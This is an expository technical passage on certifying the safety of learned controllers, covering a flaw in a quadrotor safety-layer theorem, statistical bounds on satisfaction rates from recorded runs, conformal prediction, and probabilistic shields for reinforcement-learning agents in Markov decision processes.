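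The example satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The definition of the game permits finite sets of states, so the model can serve as its own abstraction with ε = δ = 0, and the vehicle can have a single input that has no effect.

The problem is that C₁ includes the risk that a step breaks the rule immediately, but not the risk that it leads to a state from which the rule can't be kept. Half of all runs fail at B, so every run through A must succeed for the overall probability of success to be 0.5. But when a run reaches A, the supervisor ignores the chance that it could have gone to B and allows the controller another 50% risk.

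The full proofs, in the appendices of the original paper, the 2021 paper and the 2022 version, do not address this point. They show that the satisfaction probability is at least a product of the form C₁ · C₂ along some unfavourable history. Their last step is the claim that the supervisor keeps this product at η or above on every history. But the supervisor enforces this inequality only where it accepts a proposal. At B it rejects the proposal, the product is 0, and nothing checks the advisor's replacement.

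In the original paper, Zhong and colleagues choose the horizon so that the advisor's failure probability stays within the permitted limit from every state that has not yet failed. This condition excludes B as defined above, but it doesn't make the theorem true either. In a modified example, the limit is still 0.5, and the first step from the start leads to failure with probability 0.2 and to A or B with probability 0.4 each. The risky input at A fails with probability 0.375, and every input at B fails with probability 0.5. Runs that survive the second step stay safe. The advisor's failure probability is 0.4 from the start, 0 from A and 0.5 from B, so the condition holds. At A, the supervisor computes 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 and accepts the risky input. The run succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is still below 0.5.

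A stronger condition would be enough, namely that the product is at least η on every history that has not yet broken the rule. Here the product is computed with whichever input the layer actually applies, including the advisor's. Backward induction from the last step then shows that the satisfaction probability after any such history is at least η/C₁. C₁ is 1 at the start, so the bound there is η.

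The drone's model doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the copy is at 0.43 m and moving outward at 0.39 m/s. One step later it will almost certainly be past 0.4326 m, and the calculation counts the run as lost whatever the advisor does. Because the noise is Gaussian, runs have a positive probability of reaching such states, so the published argument does not establish the 0.99 figure for the drone. How far the true value could fall below 0.99 depends on how often runs reach these states. They are probably rare, given that no simulated run with the layer failed, and the real drone could still recover from some of them because it has more acceleration available than its copy.

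A small change to what the supervisor tracks gives a rule that does hold, at least within the finite model. Let W be the advisor's satisfaction probability from the current state, which the table already contains. Accepting a proposal lowers this probability from W to C₂, a drop of W − C₂. The supervisor adds up these drops during the run and accepts a proposal only if the total stays within the initial W minus η. While the advisor is in control, the expected value of W does not fall, and an accepted proposal lowers it by no more than the drop counted for that proposal. At the end, W is 1 if the run satisfied the specification and 0 if it did not, so its expected value is the satisfaction probability, which is at least η.

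In the first example, the initial W is 0.5 and the budget is zero. The risky input at A requires a budget of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the supervisor rejects it and the run succeeds with probability 0.5. In the second, the budget is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and the risky input requires 0.375, so the supervisor rejects it again and the probability stays at 0.6. The modified rule is stricter than the original after a lucky run, because reaching a safe state like A gives the controller no extra freedom. It is more lenient in another way, because the advisor's steps use none of the budget and a difficult stretch no longer prevents the network from taking control.

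## Measuring satisfaction rates from recorded runs

The theorem behind the quadrotor's safety layer has a gap, so most of the evidence for that layer comes from counting runs that satisfy the specification. Counting is also the only option for someone who has neither a model of the machine nor access to its software. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certification process for that situation. A regulator writes temporal rules, collects traces (recorded sequences of states) from a black-box robot policy and scores each trace against each rule. The designer then retrains the policy using the regulator's recommendations. ROVER has no safety layer, and its scores don't guarantee anything about future runs, but evaluating its results requires the same statistics as evaluating a safety layer.

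### Scoring a run with signal temporal logic

ROVER's rules are formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for real-valued signals. Its smallest parts are inequalities, such as "the gap is at most 0.5 m", and its time operators carry intervals. F[0,2] ψ, for example, is true if ψ is true now or within the next two steps. Each formula also has a robustness score, which is positive if the trace satisfies the formula with some margin and negative if the trace violates it. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the rules for computing it:

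- An inequality h(x) ≥ 0 has the score h(x).
- "Not" reverses the sign of a score.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- G takes the lowest score in its interval, and F takes the highest.

For the drone's rule *near*, h is 0.5 m minus the gap. Here is a trace of six steps:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
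| Score of *near* | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Score of F[0,2] *near* | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | – | – |

The score of G *near* is the lowest value in the second row, −0.12, so the trace violates the rule by 12 cm at the worst moment. A more lenient rule, G[0,3] F[0,2] *near*, requires the drone to be near at least once in any three consecutive steps. Its score is the lowest value in the third row, 0.05, so the trace satisfies it with 5 cm to spare.

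### ROVER's metrics and results

For each rule, ROVER condenses the scores of all traces into three numbers. The total robustness value (TRV) is defined as the sum of the scores, although the published tables contain the average per trace. The largest robustness value (LRV) is, despite its name, the lowest score, that of the worst trace. The average violation robustness value (AVRV) is the mean of the negative scores only. The regulator weights the rules by importance and combines these values into a safety score.

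Sakano and colleagues tried this on two policies trained by reinforcement learning. One drives a car around a track in the video game *Mario Kart*, and the other steers a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, to random goals among obstacles. They recorded 100 traces per policy before and after retraining.

| Domain | Rule | Satisfied before | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | Stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
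| Racing game | After leaving the track, return within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| Racing game | In a sharp turn, do not accelerate until the turn levels out | 87% | 95% |
| Mobile robot | After turning sharply, begin a gentle stretch of 5 steps within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
| Mobile robot | Reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Mobile robot | On coming within 0.5 m of an obstacle, move away within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

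The average rise is 39.5 percentage points. Sakano and colleagues report 43.8, which matches if the rise for the robot's sharp-turn rule is 53 points, the figure in the caption of its table. But the rates in that table, 9% and 36%, differ by 27 points.

An average robustness score can hide frequent violations. Before retraining, the car's average score on the speed rule was −0.13, which ROVER's scale classes as marginal, even though the car was speeding in 70% of the traces. Those traces averaged 11.45 km/h over the limit, so the other 30% must have averaged about 26 km/h under it, and the two groups cancelled out. On the track rule, the published averages of −17.4 and 0.8 are exactly what would result if every satisfying trace scored 1 and every violating trace scored −19. If the traces were scored this way, the average would contain no more information than the satisfaction rate. This scoring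 would also explain why the LRV and AVRV are −19 both before and after retraining.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the regulator's advice. The first robot policy was deliberately under-trained, with 500 episodes, and the second had a few hundred more episodes and a revised reward. Sakano and colleagues did not separate the two effects by training a third policy on the old reward for as long as the second. In the racing game, the new reward formula no longer includes lap time, and they report no lap times, although a slower car would stay under a speed limit more easily.

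They also ran both robot policies on a real TurtleBot3 and saw a smoother path after retraining. In the abstract, they report a 27% improvement on the real robot, but they don't say how many real runs they did, and 27 percentage points is the increase in simulation.

### From counted runs to a bound

A bound on the failure probability requires independent trials. Runs that start afresh can be independent, but the steps within a run seldom are. A hundred runs of 600 steps each therefore count as 100 trials, not 60,000. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, makes the same point about consecutive jobs in a single run, where each job starts from the state the last one left.

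A per-step violation rate does not determine the share of runs without a violation. For example, *SAGE* (2026) reports that a safety filter for cooperating robots reduced steps with collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand, but the share of collision-free runs cannot be calculated from these rates.

Suppose each run fails with probability p. Then n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this equals 0.05:

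p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20. If p were above this bound, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. A hundred clean runs support a failure probability of at most about 3%, and 299 clean runs are needed to support a satisfaction probability of 99%. The 10,000 clean simulations of the quadrotor's network support a failure probability of at most about 0.0003 under the simulated conditions. A single clean flight rules out only failure probabilities above 0.95.

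If k of the n runs failed, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the failure probability p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability 0.05. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use it to test black-box policies from outside suppliers. They prefer it to the usual normal approximation, which understates the uncertainty when p is close to 0 or 1. Supporting 99% satisfaction with 95% confidence takes 473 runs if one fails and 628 if two fail. ROVER's best result, 99 satisfying traces out of 100, supports a satisfaction probability of only about 95.3% at the same confidence.

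For an interval with two ends, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses Wilson's formula, where p̂ is the observed rate and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

Ten successes in ten runs give an interval from 72% to 100%. For ROVER's rule about accelerating in turns, the interval is 79–92% before retraining and 89–98% after. If the two policies were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time, so this improvement could be luck. The other five improvements are too large to be luck. However, these intervals describe two particular networks, and retraining with a different random seed might have produced a better or worse one.

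### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking applies this reasoning to formal specifications. A program simulates runs, checks each one against the specification and counts the violations. The number of runs needed depends only on the bound and the confidence level, so a model with 2¹⁰⁰ states needs no more runs than one with ten. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for producing verified control policies, uses a procedure that returns either a set of violating cases or a statement that, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability of violation is at most ε.

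Sampling whole runs is enough to estimate the satisfaction rate when the controller is fixed. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of finding the best achievable probability when the transition probabilities are unknown. The usual method samples transitions, computes a confidence interval for each transition's probability, and derives bounds on the best policy's value. If the bounds are too far apart, it collects more data and repeats.

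Kueffner and colleagues found that most existing versions of this method are unsound because they use the full confidence level at every repetition. Anyone who keeps sampling until the interval looks good enough will eventually be misled by a streak of lucky samples. The same mistake is easy to make when sampling whole runs.

GS and colleagues list the runs needed to certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence: 45 with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. They suggest saving effort by adding runs only while certification still looks feasible. Suppose a tester follows this advice by checking after 45, 77 and 105 runs and stopping at the first pass. A policy that fails slightly more than 5% of the time then passes with probability 0.099 at the first check, 0.046 at the second and 0.031 at the third. Its total chance of passing is about 18%, although 90% confidence allows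 at most 10%.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals that are all valid at once with the stated confidence, so the tester may stop at any time. Kueffner and colleagues' tool needed, on average, one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same idea to comparing robot policies and reports up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests.

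### A fair test of a safety layer

Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, give a good example of how to measure satisfaction rates. The controller is a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The safety layer changes a movement if it would bring the arm too close to a designated object. They simulated 624 runs in each of six conditions, with and without the layer, using the same starting states and the same random seed for the policy.

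The layer cut the share of runs that disturbed the object from 65.6% to 27.3%, while task success fell from 62.9% to 61.4%. The share of runs that finished the task without a disturbance rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. The layer altered about a quarter of the arm's movements. Agarwal and Raghunathan decided beforehand to call two rates equivalent only if the 90% interval for their difference lay within 3 percentage points of zero. The drop in task success was not statistically significant, but the rates did not meet this criterion for equivalence, so the layer may reduce task success. Agarwal and Raghunathan present the safety gain as a measurement, not a guarantee, partly because the software executes the policy's own movement whenever it can't find a safe one.

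Comparing two versions of a controller is more precise when both run from the same starting states. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) models a run's score as the sum of the controller's average score, a term for the difficulty of the starting state, and noise. When both versions start from the same state, subtracting one score from the other cancels the difficulty term.

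For pass-or-fail outcomes, *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, 12 have a failure only in the run without the layer and 2 have a failure only in the run with it. If the layer made no difference, the failure in each of these 14 pairs would be equally likely to occur in either run, and a split at least this uneven would have probability 2 × (1 + 14 + 91)/2¹⁴ ≈ 0.013.

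Detecting a smaller difference between two versions takes more runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives a figure of 57 matched pairs for a difference of 20 percentage points, and *PhAIL* (2026) gives 600 to 1,500 pairs for 5 points. Without pairing, distinguishing a 60% rate from a 70% rate takes about 356 runs for each version, according to *Physical AI* (2026).

If the noise is also the same, a pair of runs is identical until the layer first intervenes. If the noise differs, a run can succeed by chance and appear to have been rescued by the layer. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested a learned component that takes over when a simulated robot arm stalls. On a hammering task, 63.5% of the runs that had failed without the corrector succeeded with it. But 43.2% of them also succeeded when Sheng and colleagues ran the unaided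 policy again from the same start, because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. About two-thirds of the apparent rescues can therefore be explained by chance. Overall, the corrector raised the success rate by 13.5 points, but a script that moved the arm back to an earlier position did about as well. A safety layer should likewise be compared with a simple alternative, such as its own fallback controller acting alone.

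Experimenters cannot repeat the noise on real machines, and laboratory conditions also change. *Mulligan* (2026) cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, then in none of 8 from identical starting positions after an unrelated change to the room. The paper's own tests therefore alternate between the policies within one session.

The test must also be hard enough that the controller sometimes fails without a shield. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) compared an airspeed controller for a simulated F-16 fighter jet on its own, with a simple shield and with a more elaborate one. Under normal conditions, all three satisfied the specification in 100% of runs, so those runs couldn't show whether the shields helped. Under the strongest disturbances and a tighter specification, the rates were 60% without a shield, 75% with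 the simple one and 95% with the elaborate one. Each setup had only 20 runs, so the two shields differed by four runs, which could easily be chance.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) places an obstacle close to the walking robot's straight path to its goal, deliberately making failure likely. This tests how the safety filter performs in dangerous situations, but does not measure how often they arise in ordinary use.

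The satisfaction rate should be reported with two other measures. The first is the acceptance rate, which *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) calculates for each run as the share of steps at which the neural controller's proposal takes effect. Averaging these shares over runs treats each run as one sample, so this rate can have a confidence bound too. Beirami and Islam don't report the acceptance rate, but they do show that the aircraft settled more slowly with a shield. After a change of target speed, it settled in 2.3 seconds without a shield and in 6.3 seconds with the more elaborate shield.

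The second is task performance, because a robot can avoid most collisions by standing still. The filter tested in *SAGE* lowered task success from 67.3% to 59.3%, and retraining recovered the loss. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) describes one cause of such losses. A common type of filter often pushed the robot into situations that its policy had not encountered in training and struggled to recover from.

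Adding a safety filter can make a controller less safe. In *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026), the controller alone was safe in 57.8% of runs. A filter that learned during operation raised this to 80.2%, but a version trained only in advance lowered it to 18.2%. Detecting such harm requires runs of the controller without the filter.

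### Rates under other conditions

A confidence bound accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that future runs come from the same distribution of starting states, noise and surroundings as the recorded ones. ROVER's racing traces all come from one track without other traffic, and differ only because the policy is stochastic, so they can't be used to estimate how often the car would speed on a different track.

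GS and colleagues measured how much test conditions affect failure rates, using 10,000 simulated runs per setting. One policy, which had to reach a goal while limiting its contact with hazards, failed in 2.9% of runs without noise, with an upper bound of 3.3%. When they added noise to its actions and observations, it failed in 68%. Most of these failures were runs that never reached the goal, but the share of runs that broke the safety limit also rose, from 2.1% to 15.1%. Noise on the actions alone had almost no effect, so the observation noise caused the increase. The narrow interval around 2.9% was correct for runs without noise, but it could not be used to predict the failure rate with noise.

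GS and colleagues therefore test a grid of noise levels and certify only the settings where the upper bound stays below 5%. Each extra setting adds another opportunity for one to pass by chance, so they require higher confidence at each setting to keep 90% confidence across the whole set. The certificate still covers only the kinds of noise they included.

### Conformal prediction

The methods so far evaluate a controller before deployment. Conformal prediction can also be used to evaluate a run in progress. It uses a forecast's errors on past runs to turn the forecast into a bound that holds with a chosen probability, even when the forecast's quality is unknown.

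Zhao and colleagues apply conformal prediction to robustness scores. Partway through a run, they use a trained model to predict the remaining states and compute a predicted score for the whole run. They do the same for K earlier runs and subtract each run's actual score from its predicted score. They sort these errors in increasing order and take the one at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as a safety margin C. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it exceeds C with probability at most δ.

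With 99 earlier runs and δ = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest error. If C is 0.08 m and the drone's predicted score is 0.11 m, the lower bound on the actual score is 0.03 m, so the forecast is that the drone will keep to its rule.

For δ = 0.01, 99 earlier runs are enough, compared with the 299 clean runs needed above. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it is an average over all possible sets of earlier runs, and an unlucky set can give too small a margin. It is also an average over all new runs, so the error rate may be higher than δ among runs that look dangerous if it is lower among easy ones.

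The more elaborate F-16 shield uses conformal prediction to choose the throttle setting. Beirami and Islam set δ = 0.30, so the margin covers the error in the next airspeed only 70% of the time, and the method does not extend this to a bound for a whole run. They also computed the margin from flights under normal conditions and then applied it to flights with heavy disturbances. They therefore overstate the result when they describe it as a strong probabilistic guarantee under changed conditions.

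Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, observe that real applications often violate the assumption that past runs and runs in use follow the same distribution. They therefore give more weight to past runs that resemble the conditions of use, which requires some data from those conditions.

Zhao and colleagues instead assume a limit on how far the two distributions differ. One measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. If this distance is at most ε, the margin C moves from about the 1 − δ quantile of past errors to about the 1 − δ + ε quantile. In their example, also a simulated F-16, δ is 0.2 and ε is 0.142, so C moves from the 80th percentile to the 94th.

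Once the distance ε reaches δ, no finite margin is large enough. For a required probability of 0.99, the distance must therefore be less than 0.01. For GS and colleagues' policy, the failure rates alone differ by about 0.65 between the noise-free and noisy tests.

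## Grid-world shields and the bound on a whole run

Given a model of the environment, a shield can prevent violations rather than only count them in recorded runs. Researchers often study shields in grid worlds, where a robot moves from cell to cell, because the model is then finite and a computer can calculate failure probabilities exactly, without the approximation errors of the quadrotor's grid. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shield that follows a single run can limit the probability of failure over all possible runs, but only by overriding some controllers that were already safe enough.

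### The classical shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) want learning agents to obey a temporal safety specification even during training, when the agents try actions at random. They treat the problem as a game between the agent, which picks actions, and the environment, which determines what happens next. Each game state combines a state of the monitor automaton with a state of an abstraction, a finite automaton that lists what the environment can do but not how likely it is. The agent loses if the monitor automaton ever enters a marked state.

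To solve the game, a program starts with the set of lost states. It adds every state from which the environment can force the game into this set at the next move, and repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states form the winning region. In each of them, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in the region however the environment responds, and the shield allows exactly these actions.

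A water tank shows why a shield must plan ahead. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could take the tank from 94 litres to 100. It also forbids closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty a tank that holds 3. The game has 602 states, and Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield in less than a second.

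They prove two guarantees:

- **Correctness:** no run violates the specification, whatever the agent proposes, as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows.
- **Minimum interference:** the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, a violation would then have a positive probability whatever the agent did afterwards.

The experiments agree with the theory. In two grid worlds, only the agents without a shield received penalties for breaking the rules. A simulated car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than one without, which was still hitting walls at the end of its training. In the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing and left the agent's score about the same.

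However, this shield treats a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident the same as certainty. In the quadrotor's model, every action carries some risk, so the winning region would be empty.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a comparison of risks. For each action a in the current state, a model checker computes r(a), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking a. Let r* be the smallest of these values. The δ-shield, where δ is a number between 0 and 1, allows a if

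δ · r(a) ≤ r*.

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. Because the test is relative, the agent always has at least one action left, even where a fixed risk limit would block them all.

Jansen and colleagues tried this on the arcade game *PAC-MAN*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. They learned the ghosts' behaviour from observations in small mazes. The shield's model needed to include the characters' positions but not the remaining dots, which reduced it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² for one maze. They limited the shield's lookahead to ten steps, partly because errors in the learned behaviour would accumulate over longer periods. In a second test, a forklift had to deliver packages without colliding with other forklifts, and the shield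 acted only at the crossings nearest the exit.

| Scenario | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield | Average score without | Average score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 9 × 7, one ghost | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| Maze 17 × 6, two ghosts | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| Maze 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| Maze 27 × 25, four ghosts | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |
| Warehouse, eight crossings shielded | 16% | 71% | −186 | 420 |

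These figures cover 300 episodes of training. In 2018 they were good evidence that a shield helps an agent learn, but they are much weaker evidence of safety. Each game ends in either a win or a capture, so the win rate is also the satisfaction rate for the rule "never get caught". In the largest maze, the ghosts caught the shielded player in almost every game, although it collected far more dots first. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step lookahead is too short for the player to avoid being surrounded by three or four ghosts. The software also lowered δ whenever the agent stopped making progress, and nobody had set a limit on the probability of capture over a whole game.

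### How permitted risks add up

A longer lookahead would not make the δ-test such a limit. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still lead to a violation with high probability. Heck and colleagues give an example that can be pictured as a drone delivery in three legs. On each of the first two legs, the drone can take a risk-free detour or a shortcut on which it crashes with probability 0.1. The third leg is the landing, which fails with probability 0.1 whatever the drone does. Let the failure threshold ν be 0.2.

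At the start, the lowest achievable risk is 0.1 if the drone takes the detour and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 if it takes the shortcut. The second risk is less than twice the first, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows the shortcut. The numbers are the same on the second leg, so the shield allows the shortcut again. Taking one shortcut keeps the failure probability at 0.19, within the threshold, but taking both raises it to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which exceeds the threshold. With ten such legs before the landing, each shortcut would still pass the test, and a drone that took all ten would fail with probability of about 0.69.

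The δ-shield can allow an action that exceeds the limit ν by itself. Suppose ν is 0.1, the safest action fails with probability 0.1, and another fails with probability 0.15. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the riskier action. The shield can also be too strict. If the safest action has no risk, r* is 0, and any δ above 0 blocks every action with nonzero risk. An additive version avoids this by allowing an action if its risk exceeds the safest action's by at most a fixed amount, but the risks it permits add up in the same way.

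*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) discusses whether a shield should account for earlier risks. In its example, an agent makes four moves, and the probability of failure over the whole run must not exceed 0.1. Action A is always safe, and action B fails with probability 0.1. A shield that ignores the past can allow B at every move, because the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that takes B four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, whereas a shield that allows B only once keeps to the limit.

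Könighofer and colleagues prefer to ignore past risk, and object that the stricter shield blocks actions because of risks the agent has already survived. The objection has some merit, since a drone that has come through a shortcut unharmed is no worse off than one that took the detour. But the limit applies to the whole run, as assessed from its start. If 1,000 agents take B once, about 100 fail, which already reaches the limit. If the 900 survivors take B again, about 90 more fail, which exceeds it. A shield that resets the limit for survivors therefore cannot guarantee the bound on the whole run.

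### Why no shield can have both guarantees

Remembering the past is necessary, but it is not enough. Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes the history of the run and the controller's proposed choice, and returns the choice that the machine executes. The function has no access to the rest of the controller's policy. They then ask for two guarantees that extend the classical ones to a threshold ν:

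- **Safety:** with the shield, every policy fails with probability at most ν.
- **Permissiveness:** the shield never changes a policy that already fails with probability at most ν.

Their counterexample has five states, which one can picture as a start, a left room, a right room, a crash and a safe exit. From the start, the robot enters each room with probability 0.5. In either room, a careful action leads to the exit and a reckless one to the crash. Let ν = 0.5, and consider three policies:

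- *Left only* is reckless in the left room and careful in the right one. It fails with probability 0.5, so it is safe.
- *Right only* does the reverse and is also safe.
- *Both* is reckless in either room and fails with probability 1.

Suppose a shield has both guarantees. When a robot that follows *both* enters the left room and proposes the reckless action, the shield receives the same history and proposal as it would from *left only*. It must not change *left only*, which is safe, so it also allows the action under *both*. The same reasoning applies in the right room with *right only*. The shield therefore never changes *both*, and the robot crashes in every run, which contradicts the safety guarantee.

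The proof extends to every threshold ν strictly between 0 and 1. Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. From the start, the run crashes immediately with probability ν − x, reaches the exit with probability 1 − ν − x, and enters each room with probability x. Being reckless in one room makes the failure probability exactly ν, and being reckless in both makes it ν + x.

The failure probability depends on what the policy does in every branch that chance could have selected, but the shield has information about only one branch. More memory or computing power would not help, because the shield's input is identical in the two cases. Designers could tell *left only* from *both* if they could check what the network would have done in the other room. But doing this for every state that a run might have reached amounts to verifying the network, which a safety layer is supposed to make unnecessary.

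This problem does not arise at ν = 0, because a single branch with any chance of failure makes the whole policy unsafe, regardless of the other branches. The classical shield can therefore be both safe and fully permissive. The quadrotor's acceptance rule uses a threshold above 0 and also relies on one history, so no repair could have given it both properties in every model.

### Incurred risk

A shield must therefore be built on some assumption about the branches for which it has no information. Heck and colleagues construct one shield on the best-case assumption and another on the worst-case assumption.

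Let Vmin(s) be the lowest achievable probability of failure from state s, and let Qmin(s, a) be the probability of failure if the agent takes action a now and the safest actions afterwards. The difference Qmin(s, a) − Vmin(s) is the extra risk of choosing a. The incurred risk of a history is the sum of these extra risks, including that of the proposed action, each weighted by the probability of getting that far:

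incurred risk = Σ P(hₖ) · [Qmin(sₖ, aₖ) − Vmin(sₖ)].

Here hₖ is the history up to step k, and P(hₖ) is its probability given the actions taken. When a controller chooses at random, the formula uses the average of Qmin over its possible actions.

The optimistic shield allows an action if the incurred risk is at most ν − Vmin(start). Otherwise it restricts the controller to the safest actions. In the three-leg delivery, the limit is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut incurs 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield allows it. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the total to 0.171, so the shield forces the detour. The drone then fails with probability 0.19.

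The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy. A policy's failure probability equals Vmin(start) plus the sum of the weighted extra risks of all the histories it can produce. If the policy is safe, that sum is at most ν − Vmin(start), so the part from any single path is also at most ν − Vmin(start).

But the shield adds up risk along only one path at a time. In the five-state model, the reckless action in the left room adds a risk of 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, exactly the limit, and the reckless action in the right room adds the same. The shield allows both, even though a policy that is reckless in both rooms fails with probability 1. The shield guarantees only that the choices observed so far are consistent with some safe policy, one that is as careful as possible in all other branches.

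The budget rule that repairs the quadrotor's supervisor adds up the same extra risks without the weights P(hₖ). In the five-state model, the reckless action then adds 1 to the total in either room, which exceeds the budget of 0.5, so the rule blocks it in both. The rule is safe, and it overrides both *left only* and *right only*. By the theorem, any safe shield must override at least one of them. Heck and colleagues do not test an unweighted rule. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, takes the related approach of training agents that track their own safety budget.

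The pessimistic shield assumes that the controller takes the most dangerous actions in every other branch, and allows a risky action only once the observed path contains enough caution to make up for that. Let Vmax and Qmax be the highest failure probabilities, defined in the same way as Vmin and Qmin. The shield computes

incurred safety = Σ P(hₖ) · [Vmax(sₖ) − Qmax(sₖ, aₖ)]

and allows the proposed action if the result is at least Vmax(start) − ν. In the delivery, the worst policy fails with probability 0.271, so the drone must first earn 0.071. The shortcut on the first leg earns nothing, and the shield blocks it. The detour earns 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081, after which the drone may take the shortcut on the second leg. In the five-state model, the shield blocks the reckless action in both rooms.

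This shield is safe by a similar argument. The incurred safety of one path is at most Vmax(start) minus the failure probability of the shielded policy. Once the incurred safety reaches Vmax(start) − ν, the failure probability is at most ν, whatever happens in the other branches. If it never reaches that value, the controller takes only the safest actions.

Late in a long run, a single action has little effect on either calculation, because P(hₖ) shrinks quickly. If each step has two equally likely outcomes, a particular 20-step history has a probability of about one in a million. A reckless action at that point adds almost nothing to the incurred risk, so the optimistic shield allows it. A careful action adds almost nothing to the incurred safety, so it does not help the controller under the pessimistic shield.

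### Dividing the permitted risk in advance

A middle course in the five-state model is to fix the shield before any run begins so that it allows the reckless action in the left room and blocks it in the right one. Every policy then fails with probability at most 0.5. This shield leaves *left only* unchanged but alters *right only*. A shield could instead split the risk between the rooms, allowing the reckless action with probability up to 0.3 in the left room and up to 0.7 in the right. The bound is the same, since 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5.

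Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any additional policy without becoming unsafe. Each of the divisions above gives a saturated shield, and none is more permissive than the others, because each allows policies that the others block. Which one is best depends on where the controller needs freedom. The pessimistic shield permits only what every saturated shield permits. After any history, the optimistic shield permits whatever at least one saturated shield permits. This is why it fails in the five-state model, where it uses the same allowance twice.

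A saturated shield always exists, but for models with cycles the existence proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no way to compute one. If no run can return to an earlier state, linear programming can find one.

For the general case, they build a shield step by step from a log of the controller's behaviour. They start from the classical shield, which they extend to models with unavoidable risk by letting it allow only the safest actions. A program then goes through the log one entry at a time, where each entry is a history and the action the controller proposed after it. The program adds the entry to the shield, along with the earlier choices that lead to it, and computes the highest failure probability any policy could now reach under the shield. If this probability exceeds ν, the program discards the entry.

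Suppose the reckless action in the left room comes first in the log of the five-state model. Adding it gives a worst case of 0.5, so the program keeps it. Adding the reckless action in the right room would then raise the worst case to 1, so the program rejects it. If the order were reversed, the program would keep the action in the right room and reject the one in the left. An unimportant entry early in the log can therefore block a useful one later. The finished shield makes the same decisions as some saturated shield on the entries in its log, and it allows only the safest actions on histories that the log doesn't contain.

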